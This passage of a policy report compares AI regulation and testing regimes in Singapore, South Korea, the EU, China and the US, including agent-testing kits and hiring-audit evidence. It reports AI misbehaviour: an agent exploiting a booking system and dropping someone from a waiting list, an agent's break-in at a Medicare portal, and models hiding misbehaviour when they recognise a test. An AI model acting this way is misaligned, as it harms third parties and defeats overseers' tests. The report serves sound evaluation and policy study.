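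MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) describes a protocol that MAS is already working on to check an agent's identity, authority and mandate. A related system would check an agent's authority before each transaction and keep a record for auditors, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). With such checks, a bank could refuse a payment that exceeds an agent's mandate even if the agent's owner had set no limits of its own.

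### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, as a pilot in 2022 and released the code for anyone to use in 2023. The framework is meant to help companies that are advised to "test for fairness" but don't know how. A company runs the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand its model or data to anyone.

AI Verify combines technical tests with process checks. Suppose an insurer has a model that flags suspicious claims.

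1. The insurer loads the model and a set of past claims whose outcomes it knows.
2. It chooses a fairness measure and the groups to compare. The software might find that the model wrongly flags 4% of honest claims from men and 9% of those from women.
3. Other tests show which facts most influence the model and how its results change when the input contains small errors.
4. The insurer answers a checklist on how it built and manages the model, with documents as evidence. For example, it records why it chose that fairness measure and who approved it.
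5. The software puts the results and answers into a report.

The original technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. The process checks cover 11 principles, including accountability, security and human oversight, which software can't measure directly. Using both is useful because the tests can find the five-point gap at an insurer with excellent paperwork, and the process checks can find that nobody is responsible for a model that passes every test.

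AI Verify doesn't set a limit for that gap, and its developers don't promise that a tested system is safe or unbiased. The insurer decides whether five points is too much, as a developer does under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. But an EU authority can ask to see the developer's reasoning, while the Singaporean insurer can set a bad report aside without disclosing it.

The original tests worked on models that classify or predict, not on models that generate text. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing large language models and the applications built on them. In benchmarking, the toolkit sends the application a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to make the application misbehave, and the toolkit can automatically produce variations of their prompts.

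A company can compare benchmark results over time, but a developer can prepare for questions it already knows. Red-teaming can find faults that nobody had listed, but its results depend on the testers' skill and patience. China's chatbot standard sets sample sizes and pass marks, while Moonshot lets each company choose its own. That suits a free tool for many kinds of product, but it makes two companies' results hard for a customer to compare.

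### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

Testing a language model shows only part of how an application built on it will behave, because the application adds its own documents, instructions and connections to other software. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how to test such applications in real use. The pilot brought together 16 specialist testing firms and 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. The applications came from fields such as finance and health care, and included chatbots and tools for summarising documents. The pilot's findings came out that May.

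The lessons are easiest to follow through one example, such as a hospital tool that summarises patients' records and suggests when each patient should return.

Tests should check what matters in the setting where the tool is used. A general benchmark might check whether a hospital's AI tool uses offensive language, but the hospital cares much more about whether it leaves out an allergy or suggests a return visit in five years instead of one.

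The hospital's records may contain few of the rare cases in which the tool is most likely to fail, and privacy rules may keep testers from seeing them. Doctors and testers therefore have to write realistic test cases, which takes time.

Testing each step inside the application shows the developer which part to repair when the final summary is wrong. The tool may have retrieved the wrong record, misread a table or drawn a bad conclusion from correct facts.

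**Testers should use AI judges with care.** People can't read thousands of summaries, so testers often have another language model mark them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a dangerous error. A judge that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 4% of the good summaries will flag 78, of which 40 are dangerous and 38 are fine. It will also miss ten dangerous summaries. The hospital wouldn't know this unless doctors had checked a sample of the judge's work.

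The pilot was a study of testing methods, not of how safe applications are. Its participants volunteered, so even a full set of their results would be weak evidence about the average chatbot. The four lessons about method don't depend on typical participants, however, and a regulator writing a compulsory test would need to know them all. IMDA followed the pilot with a permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

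### Testing an agent in four steps

On 14 October 2026 IMDA announced a Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. It follows a similar kit for chatbots and other language model applications, released in January. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that more than 20 deployers and testers contributed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

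The kit's main idea is to check how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a confirmed booking could have counted this as a success.

AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the four steps: identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The furniture shop could apply them to its refund agent as follows.

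1. **Identify risks.** The agent could refund the wrong amount, look at other customers' orders or let a customer trick it into breaking the S$100 limit.
2. **Design tests.** The shop writes 200 refund requests with known correct outcomes. Some are ordinary. In others, the customer gives an incomplete order number or falsely claims that a manager has approved a large refund.
3. **Analyse results and logs.** The agent reaches the right outcome in 188 cases, or 94%. The logs show that in 14 of those cases it opened a stranger's order while looking for the right one. Only 174 cases, or 87%, were correct throughout.
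4. **Monitor and retest.** The shop changes the database permissions so that the agent can open only the order linked to the customer's login, and then repeats all 200 tests. Once the agent is in use, staff read a sample of its logs each week. The shop runs the tests again whenever its supplier updates the model.

Suppose that in three of the 12 failures the agent accepted the false claim about a manager and tried to make a refund above S$100, but the payment system blocked all three. The shop has learned that its safeguard works and that customers can fool its agent. It would be a mistake to rely on the safeguard alone, because the limit could disappear when someone replaces the payment system.

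Testing with two hundred invented requests can't cover every trick a real customer might try, and an agent may behave better when it detects a test than it does in real use. The step after deployment is therefore as important as the first three. It is also the step a busy company is most likely to drop, because nobody outside the company will ask for the logs.

### Accredited testers

A small company may have no one who can design such tests, and it will have trouble telling a good testing firm from a bad one. The AI Verify Foundation announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 and accredited the first five firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

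An applicant goes through technical, operational and financial evaluations, which according to Chee cover its testing competence, track record, ability to deliver the work and financial sustainability. The accreditation lasts one year and covers specific skills, so a firm recognised for testing chatbots isn't automatically recognised for testing agents. Both features suit a field that changes quickly, as agents have gone from a curiosity to a widely sold product since 2024.

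The financial check is reasonable because a firm that goes bankrupt can't repeat its tests when the model changes, and one that badly needs its next contract is easier to pressure. But the reported criteria mainly concern whether a firm can do the work. California's scheme for independent verifiers, which has yet to designate any, also covers conflicts of interest and control by the companies being assessed. In Singapore, clients choose and pay their own testers, so the programme would be stronger if it published equally clear rules on independence.

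The foundation accredits testing firms, not the products they test. A company that hires Resaro to test its agent can truthfully advertise that an accredited tester examined it, even if the resulting report is damning, so buyers need to ask for the report.

### Who volunteers

Singapore does not penalise companies for skipping AI Verify, the starter kits or the accredited testers, so the companies that volunteer are likely to be those with skilled staff, careful managers and little to hide.

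Suppose 100 companies each run one customer service agent. Twenty of the companies are well prepared, and 5% of their agents have a serious fault. The other 80 are not well prepared, and 30% of their agents have a serious fault. If only the well-prepared companies have their agents tested, the testers will find one faulty agent and miss 24. Anyone who judged the industry by those tests would put the fault rate at 5%, when it is 25%.

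A voluntary scheme can still reach less careful companies through their customers. If a bank won't buy an AI agent without a report from an accredited tester, the developer needs a report to make the sale. The MAS guidelines make this more likely in finance, because banks are responsible for their suppliers' AI. It is less likely for hiring tools, because any harm falls on rejected applicants, who have no say in the purchase, rather than on the employer.

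The main argument for Singapore's approach is that it can respond quickly to new technology. IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026 and the kit for testing them less than nine months later. The European standards bodies published their first standard for high-risk AI 41 months after the Commission's request. The comparison is a little unfair, because following a European standard has legal effects, so more people have reason to argue over each sentence. Voluntary rules aren't always quick either, as nearly three years will have passed between MAS's draft guidelines and their full application.

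The second advantage is practical knowledge. Officials who have watched 16 firms test real applications know that test data is scarce and that AI models used to grade the results make mistakes, which legislators who write "appropriate testing" into a statute often don't know. Companies may also speak more openly about a failed test to officials who can't fine them.

IMDA has also mapped AI Verify's checks to the American NIST framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork. In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Singapore will chair the Southeast Asian group ASEAN in 2027 and wants its members to adopt common testing tools for agents. Shared standards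 and tools may give a small country more influence over foreign developers than a national law would. But foreign authorities don't have to accept a Singaporean test as a result, so a developer with a good AI Verify report still has to complete the EU's conformity assessment for a high-risk system.

On balance, Singapore's voluntary approach is useful for learning how to test AI but does little to make reluctant companies do it. Singapore could keep its frameworks voluntary for most uses and require testing for a few, such as software that screens job applicants for large employers. Five accredited firms would be too few to check every product at once, so the requirement would have to start small or allow self-tests that officials can inspect.

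### Stronger safeguards under study

The government may be moving in that direction. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, called AI companies' existing safeguards insufficient for more capable models. Malicious users can get around content filters and pre-release testing by switching to openly available models. Four days later she told parliament in a written reply that Singapore was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. She did not list the uses or give a date for a decision.

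The questions in parliament followed the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. No Singaporean government agency had received a report of a similar attack. Alex Yam, another member of parliament, asked whether developers must promptly notify the authorities of such incidents. Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, did not cite any such duty. He said he "certainly welcomes" developers taking responsibility, according to AsiaOne, but that organisations in Singapore must protect themselves and cannot wait for others to tell them about an attack. The government is reviewing its existing rules on incident reporting.

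Tan's answer makes sense for criminals, who don't report their own attacks. It is weaker for a case like the Medicare break-in, where OpenAI recorded the incident about four weeks before it warned the Australian agency. A reporting duty would have helped there, however good the portal's defences were. Tan also called the risks of agents "extensions of existing challenges", a phrase the ministry had used in its October 2025 reply, before any of that summer's incidents.

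In a September post, Teo suggested a more ambitious model. She compared AI with civil aviation, where "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" keep passengers safe, and wrote that AI would eventually need something similar. Airlines must have their aircraft inspected, so if she means the comparison literally, some of Singapore's tests will have to become compulsory.

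## How the same two products fare under each set of rules

To show how these regimes differ, this section applies each of them to two invented products. One is software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, which its developer sells to employers. The other is a general-purpose model that its developer offers to the public as a chatbot.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. The tool ranks them, recruiters read the top 100 CVs, and a manager chooses whom to hire. One applicant ranks 640th, so the employer rejects her without anyone reading her CV.

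The table covers rules on AI and automated decisions as of early December 2026. Discrimination law applies separately in most of these places.

| Status | Place | Who has duties | What they must do before use | What the applicant can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force, fines deferred | South Korea | Developer and any reseller, if the tool is high-impact | Check the tool's status; plan for risks, oversight and explanations | An explanation, where reasonably possible |
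| In force | China | Usually nobody, as the tool isn't a public service | Nothing under the filing rules | Nothing under the filing rules |
| From 10 December 2026 | Australia | Larger employers | Mention the software in their privacy policy | Nothing about her own case |
| From 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Developer and employer | Developer discloses known risks; employer gives notice | Reasons, correction of errors, and human review where commercially reasonable |
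| From 1 January 2027 | California | Larger employers, if no person is really involved in the decision | Give notice | Information about the tool's role and, in some cases, an opt-out |
| From 2 December 2027 | EU | Developer and employer | Developer tests and assesses the tool; employer arranges oversight and tells applicants | An explanation of the tool's role |
| Proposed | South Korea | Amendments would revise who has duties | Not settled | Not settled |
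| Guidance only | US (federal), Singapore | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | Nothing |

South Korea already has a law aimed at such tools, but it may not cover this one. Park (2026) reports in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry's guideline treats only "fully automated hiring" as high-impact. The developer would argue that the hiring is not fully automated because a manager makes the final choice, but the applicant could reply that in her case the software decided alone.

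Even if the tool is high-impact, Korean law may mainly protect the employer rather than the applicant. EU law requires both the developer and the employer to protect the applicant. The Korean ministry's guidelines class the employer as a "user", according to Park, so the developer and any reseller mainly have to protect the employer. Park contrasts this with environmental law, which protects everyone a product may harm, whether or not they bought it. Unlike the employer, the applicant has no contract with the developer to rely on for protection.

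The ministry read the law this way to spare ordinary businesses from regulation, though in places its guidelines recommend protecting affected people too. The presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments to fix the problem. Park chaired the group whose draft was the prototype for that proposal and so isn't a neutral observer, but the example of the job applicant is hard to rebut. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law*, a law firm's guide for employers, also finds no broad duty to disclose the use of AI at work, though it says applicants may come to expect disclosure.

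Colorado treats human involvement with more suspicion. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the final rules, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November, keep the presumption that a score the employer looked at influenced the decision. To rebut it, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the authority to disagree. Here the employer has no such evidence, because nobody read the applicant's CV.

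How much the manager's role matters therefore depends on the jurisdiction. It could take the tool outside the rules in South Korea and California. In Colorado, the employer would have to prove that a person's review was real. In the EU, the tool is high-risk whatever the manager does, because it profiles people.

Privacy law fills part of the gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the main data protection laws of South Korea and China already let people challenge significant decisions that software makes alone. But the applicant must first learn that software made the decision, and none of these rights would let her find out that the tool ranks women or older people too low.

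Only the EU will clearly require the developer to look for that kind of bias before selling the tool, though a tool first sold before December 2027 could be exempt. Colorado gives the applicant stronger rights after a rejection but doesn't require anyone to test the tool. No place in the table offers both the EU's testing and Colorado's right to a human review, which together would protect her best.

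### A general-purpose model

The second product has 200 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The standard estimate gives its training compute:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A later version has twice as many parameters and is trained on five times as many tokens, so its training takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $2 billion and releases both models to the public worldwide.

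| Status | Place | Trigger | Model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report incidents | Same duties |
| In force | South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP and two other conditions | No safety duties for large models | Safety duties, if it meets the other conditions |
| In force | California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Must publish a safety framework and release report, and report incidents |
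| In force | China | Public launch | Tests and filing | Same duties |
| From 1 January 2027 | New York | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Not covered | Much as in California, plus registration and fees |
| Proposed | Australia | "Most technologically advanced" models; no figure yet | Unclear | Unclear |
| Proposed | US (Congress) | Differs between three proposals | Not settled | Not settled |
| Voluntary | US (federal) | Classified hacking benchmark | Testing if the developer agrees | Same |
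| Guidance only | Singapore | None | Advice on testing and disclosure | Same |

The smaller model crosses only the EU's compute threshold. Schwab and colleagues point out that the EU presumes a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP carries systemic risk, while the same model falls outside the Korean category. The developer might have a good case for rebutting the EU's presumption, since Epoch AI estimates cited by Park put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about forty times as much as the smaller model. The smaller model may also qualify for the "similarly safe" exception to independent evaluation in the EU's Code of Practice.

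If the model is trained with ten times the compute, its developer takes on more duties in California, from January in New York, and probably in South Korea. Its EU duties stay the same. The larger model still uses only about a quarter of Grok 4's estimated training compute, so the 10²⁶ threshold no longer covers only the few most powerful models. No Korean model reaches that threshold, according to Park, so for now South Korea's safety duties for large models can affect only foreign developers.

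If the developer's revenue were below $500 million, California and New York would not require a safety framework even for the larger model. The EU has no such exemption.

Chinese officials would put both models through the same procedure, and the smaller one could do worse if it refused too many harmless questions. The American benchmark does not depend on size either, so a small model that is unusually good at hacking could qualify. This makes the benchmark better than counting operations for finding such models.

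### Similar duties, different consequences

Most of these governments sort AI by its use, its capability or both, and nearly all require or recommend written records. Reporting of serious incidents is also spreading, but the details differ widely. Suppose the larger model escapes its developer's control and causes a death. If South Korea's safety duties apply, the developer must report it to South Korea within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours, the EU's Code of Practice allows 10 days, and California allows 15 days.

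Other jurisdictions may set no reporting deadline. Half of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have no reporting duty of their own, and only three provisions in the sample include both a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Under every duty they found, a company has to report only on what it controls. If five chatbots each gave the same dangerous advice, and no single case was serious enough to report, no authority would be responsible for spotting the pattern.

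Independent evaluation has a growing role. The EU's Code normally requires it, California is setting up a scheme for verifiers, Singapore accredits testers, and Australia plans to make frontier developers accept outside evaluation. But self-assessment is still the norm. Of the 136 evaluation provisions in the same study, 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. Outside assessors mostly come in at certification, when a model's design is harder to change than during development.

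The largest practical difference is whether a bad test result can stop a release. In China it normally can, while under the EU's Code the developer decides whether to release. California's and New York's frontier laws don't let officials block a release. The American federal process doesn't either, although the Commerce Department showed in June that it could use export controls to similar effect.

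How each product is treated depends partly on who decides whether it is risky. In the EU and South Korea, the developer mostly decides for the CV tool. For the general-purpose model, the EU, California and New York first screen by a compute threshold, while the NSA's director decides under the American voluntary process.

The public learns the most in California, while in the EU, China and the American federal process, mainly officials see the detailed results. Developers pay for most testing, including most outside evaluation. New York's approach of funding its oversight office through fees on developers is a better model, because a developer can't take its fee elsewhere after an unwelcome finding.

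### Do other countries copy EU law?

Many people expected the AI Act to set the world's standard, as the GDPR did for privacy. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) divides this "Brussels effect" into two kinds. In the de jure kind, other governments copy EU law. In the de facto kind, companies apply EU rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product would cost more.

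South Korea is the best example of the de jure kind. Park writes that lawmakers modelled the Act on the EU's but made it less strict. The ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, while influential civil society groups wanted EU-style protection. ECIPE, a trade policy think tank, argues that the Korean law is not the "progeny of Brussels" and stresses the country's own habit of regulating early, as with its 2015 cloud computing law.

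Park's account is more convincing because it follows the drafting in detail, but it also shows how much came from abroad. The term "high-impact AI" reflects a Canadian bill, and the rules for the largest models draw partly on California's SB 1047. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 and the governor vetoed SB 1047, so of the three foreign models, only the EU's became law.

The other cases give the theory less support. Colorado passed the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules and then repealed it. Australia proposed similar guardrails and dropped them. Singapore published its first framework two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, so Singapore can't have copied the Act. China built its procedure around public launch, a test the EU doesn't use to decide which systems are high-risk.

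Of all the cases, New York's rules are the closest copy, taking most of their wording from California. The University of Turku post cites the scholar Wenlong Li, who calls California's influence on other lawmakers the "New California Effect". For frontier models, that influence now looks at least as strong as the EU's. South Korea and New York both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and none of the other governments has adopted the EU's lower one.

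Latin American bills draw more on the EU's approach. The AI Policy Observatory's *All country summaries*, from the University of Zurich, describes Brazil's bill as heavily influenced by the AI Act and Colombia's as inspired by it. Neither had become law when the observatory last updated those pages in mid-2025, and Brazil's was still in committee a year later. Chile has had a bill since 2024. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government's text closely follows the EU's, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports broader criticism that EU-style rules may not suit the norms, economies and enforcement capacity of developing countries.

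Recent comparisons mostly agree that governments have converged more on vocabulary than on binding law. Coringrato found in 2025 that the EU's risk-based approach was spreading unevenly, and that its language was often adopted without enforcement. Schwab and colleagues found that the rules in twenty jurisdictions are similar in form but differ in force. Sixteen address at least three of the study's four subjects (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but half of the twenty have no binding rules on general-purpose AI in force. Other jurisdictions have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, but none in the sample has adopted by name its classification of general-purpose models.

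That study may overstate how similar the rules are, because the researchers took some of the subjects they looked for from EU law. They acknowledge that this partly explains why the EU covers the subjects most completely. The finding about weak legal force doesn't have this problem, since it depends on whether each rule is binding.

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from another think tank, CEPA, goes further and argues that few countries are copying the AI Act. That is broadly right about the Act as a whole, but the paper's description of Australia as considering only minor changes to existing law is out of date. Australia has since promised binding duties for frontier developers that resemble parts of the EU's Code of Practice. Governments may be more willing to copy a few duties for a handful of rich companies than to copy a long law that affects every employer.

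Crum suggests a different theory, experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertainty try different rules, watch the results and copy selectively. This fits the borrowing better. South Korea took ideas from three places, and its ministry plans to revise its impact assessment guideline to match the EU's template once that is available. But in this theory governments also learn from results, and there have been few so far. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, before any of the AI Act's duties had started, and Colorado replaced its 2024 law without ever enforcing it.

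A stronger Brussels effect wouldn't necessarily be good for people's rights. Crum cites Almada and Radu (2024), who argue that the AI Act protects fundamental rights poorly because it relies on methods from product safety law. Countries that copied the Act would copy that weakness. In the rejected applicant's case, the Act makes the developer assess the tool but gives her no right to have a person reconsider her application.

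Companies could spread EU rules even if governments don't, but only where keeping a separate version for Europe is expensive. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides. Christoph (2026) points out that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full paperwork only to European customers, but Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, so adapting them for each market would cost too much.

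The CV tool's developer can easily sell it in Singapore without the documentation that Europe requires. But if European testing leads the developer to retrain a biased tool, it has little reason to keep selling the old version elsewhere, so applicants in Singapore could benefit from a test that their own law doesn't require. Training the general-purpose model to refuse hacking requests could also protect people everywhere, but the report explaining why the model is safe would go only to the AI Office.

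There is little direct evidence yet of the AI Act's influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentions the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence because the study came out three months after the duties for general-purpose models began, and a privacy policy is an unlikely place to describe how a company tests a model for hacking skills.

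## Evidence on whether duties, tests and voluntary schemes work

Most of the duties described so far are too new for anyone to have studied their effects. The best evidence on whether a binding AI rule changes what companies do comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. Researchers and a state auditor have since checked how employers responded.

### New York City's hiring audits

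An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the result on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. Dividing the women's rate of 40% by the men's 50% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 still complies by posting the result.

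In late 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they and the researchers who checked their work found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Missing audits don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One bases 60% of its decision on the score, while the other gives the score 30% and an interview 40%. Only the first needs an audit, but outsiders can't tell the two apart because they can't see the weights.

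Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. When an audit is missing, the employer may have no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations in all. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers may also keep their audits private, because a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, which can cost far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably show better ratios than the unpublished ones.

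Even a posted audit can miss bias if data on applicants are missing. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that many lacked data on applicants' sex or ethnicity. If another 20 women had applied for the job above without stating their sex, and none had advanced, the true ratio would have been 0.67, but the audit would still have shown 0.8.

Calculating one ratio for all jobs together can hide more than calculating a ratio for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the distinction. An invented example shows how much it can matter.

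| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 for women |
| Nurse | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 for men |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The tool treats one sex badly in each job, and the combined audit shows perfect equality.

### What the state auditor found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools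 never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. The review therefore could not identify employers that had broken the law in the most obvious way, by publishing no audit.

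The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, many of which were misrouted, so it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding offenders without waiting for complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. Nobody has yet studied whether employers have responded.

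The New York law is good evidence that a duty achieves little when companies can quietly exempt themselves and officials rarely check, but it reveals little about binding duties in general. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so the law changed some conduct, though perhaps not as lawmakers intended.

Other governments' rules share this weakness to different degrees. Korean companies can also exempt themselves without telling the public. The EU will at least require developers to register the systems they exempt, and Colorado goes further with a presumption that the employer has to rebut.

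### Promises to the White House

Voluntary promises are easier to study because companies usually make them in public. In 2023 fifteen companies gave the White House eight commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its model for dangerous behaviour. For each question, a company got a point if it had published enough evidence for a yes by the end of 2024.

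The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple scored four. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none of the other five got more than two of the three available points. The average therefore can't exceed 21%, so of the two averages the study gives, 17% and 22.9%, only the lower can be right.

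The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is more worrying than the result on weights, because a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model, but a reward can only attract reports if people know about it.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. It could also score well by publishing an excellent policy and then ignoring it. The scoring can also be generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically.

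The study also can't show that the promises had any effect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies, but they may have been more careful before they signed. Testing this would have required scoring all 16 companies before 2023, and ideally some similar companies that never signed.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

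At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that had appeared against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is fairer to compare the companies with what the AI industry already does, and a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

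The study also found more direct evidence of how companies behaved. Six companies that had promised a framework had not published one. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, despite a commitment to share them. A draft of xAI's framework had set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final framework, published the month after the model, omitted the thresholds. A percentage score based only on the final framework would not show this change.

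The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers graded nine companies' frameworks between B- and F. They found that five large developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and the United States, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs.

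The timing of Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that binding law leads companies to publish more, though not necessarily to commit to more. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, weeks before California's SB 53 took effect, as a separate document from its older voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues kept scoring the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A pause is probably the greatest sacrifice a developer can promise, because its rivals may carry on. Their retreat is stronger evidence about voluntary schemes than any average score. SB 53 wouldn't have stopped them, since developers can still loosen their own frameworks.

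### What a pre-release test can show

A model that breaks into a well-defended test network clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have given it too little time, or it may not have tried.

The number of tests also matters. A model that takes no harmful action in 300 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 300. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times a day if customers gave it a million similar tasks daily. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and so ten times as much access to the model.

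Rules often leave auditors and companies to negotiate access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York City's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to a hiring tool or what evidence to collect. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the software company's training data. Two honest auditors could therefore follow the same law and reach different results. No good study seems to have given separate teams different amounts of time with the same frontier model and compared what they found.

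### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that the model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Experimental evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which researchers altered a model's reasoning about its situation. Covert misbehaviour rose when they suppressed the thought that it might be in a test, and fell when they introduced that thought. A good result on that kind of test therefore partly reflects the model's awareness of being tested.

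Developers try to measure the problem by counting how often a model says it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the developer's safety tests with real use. Beam mentioned testing about as often in both, except in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but the developer warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

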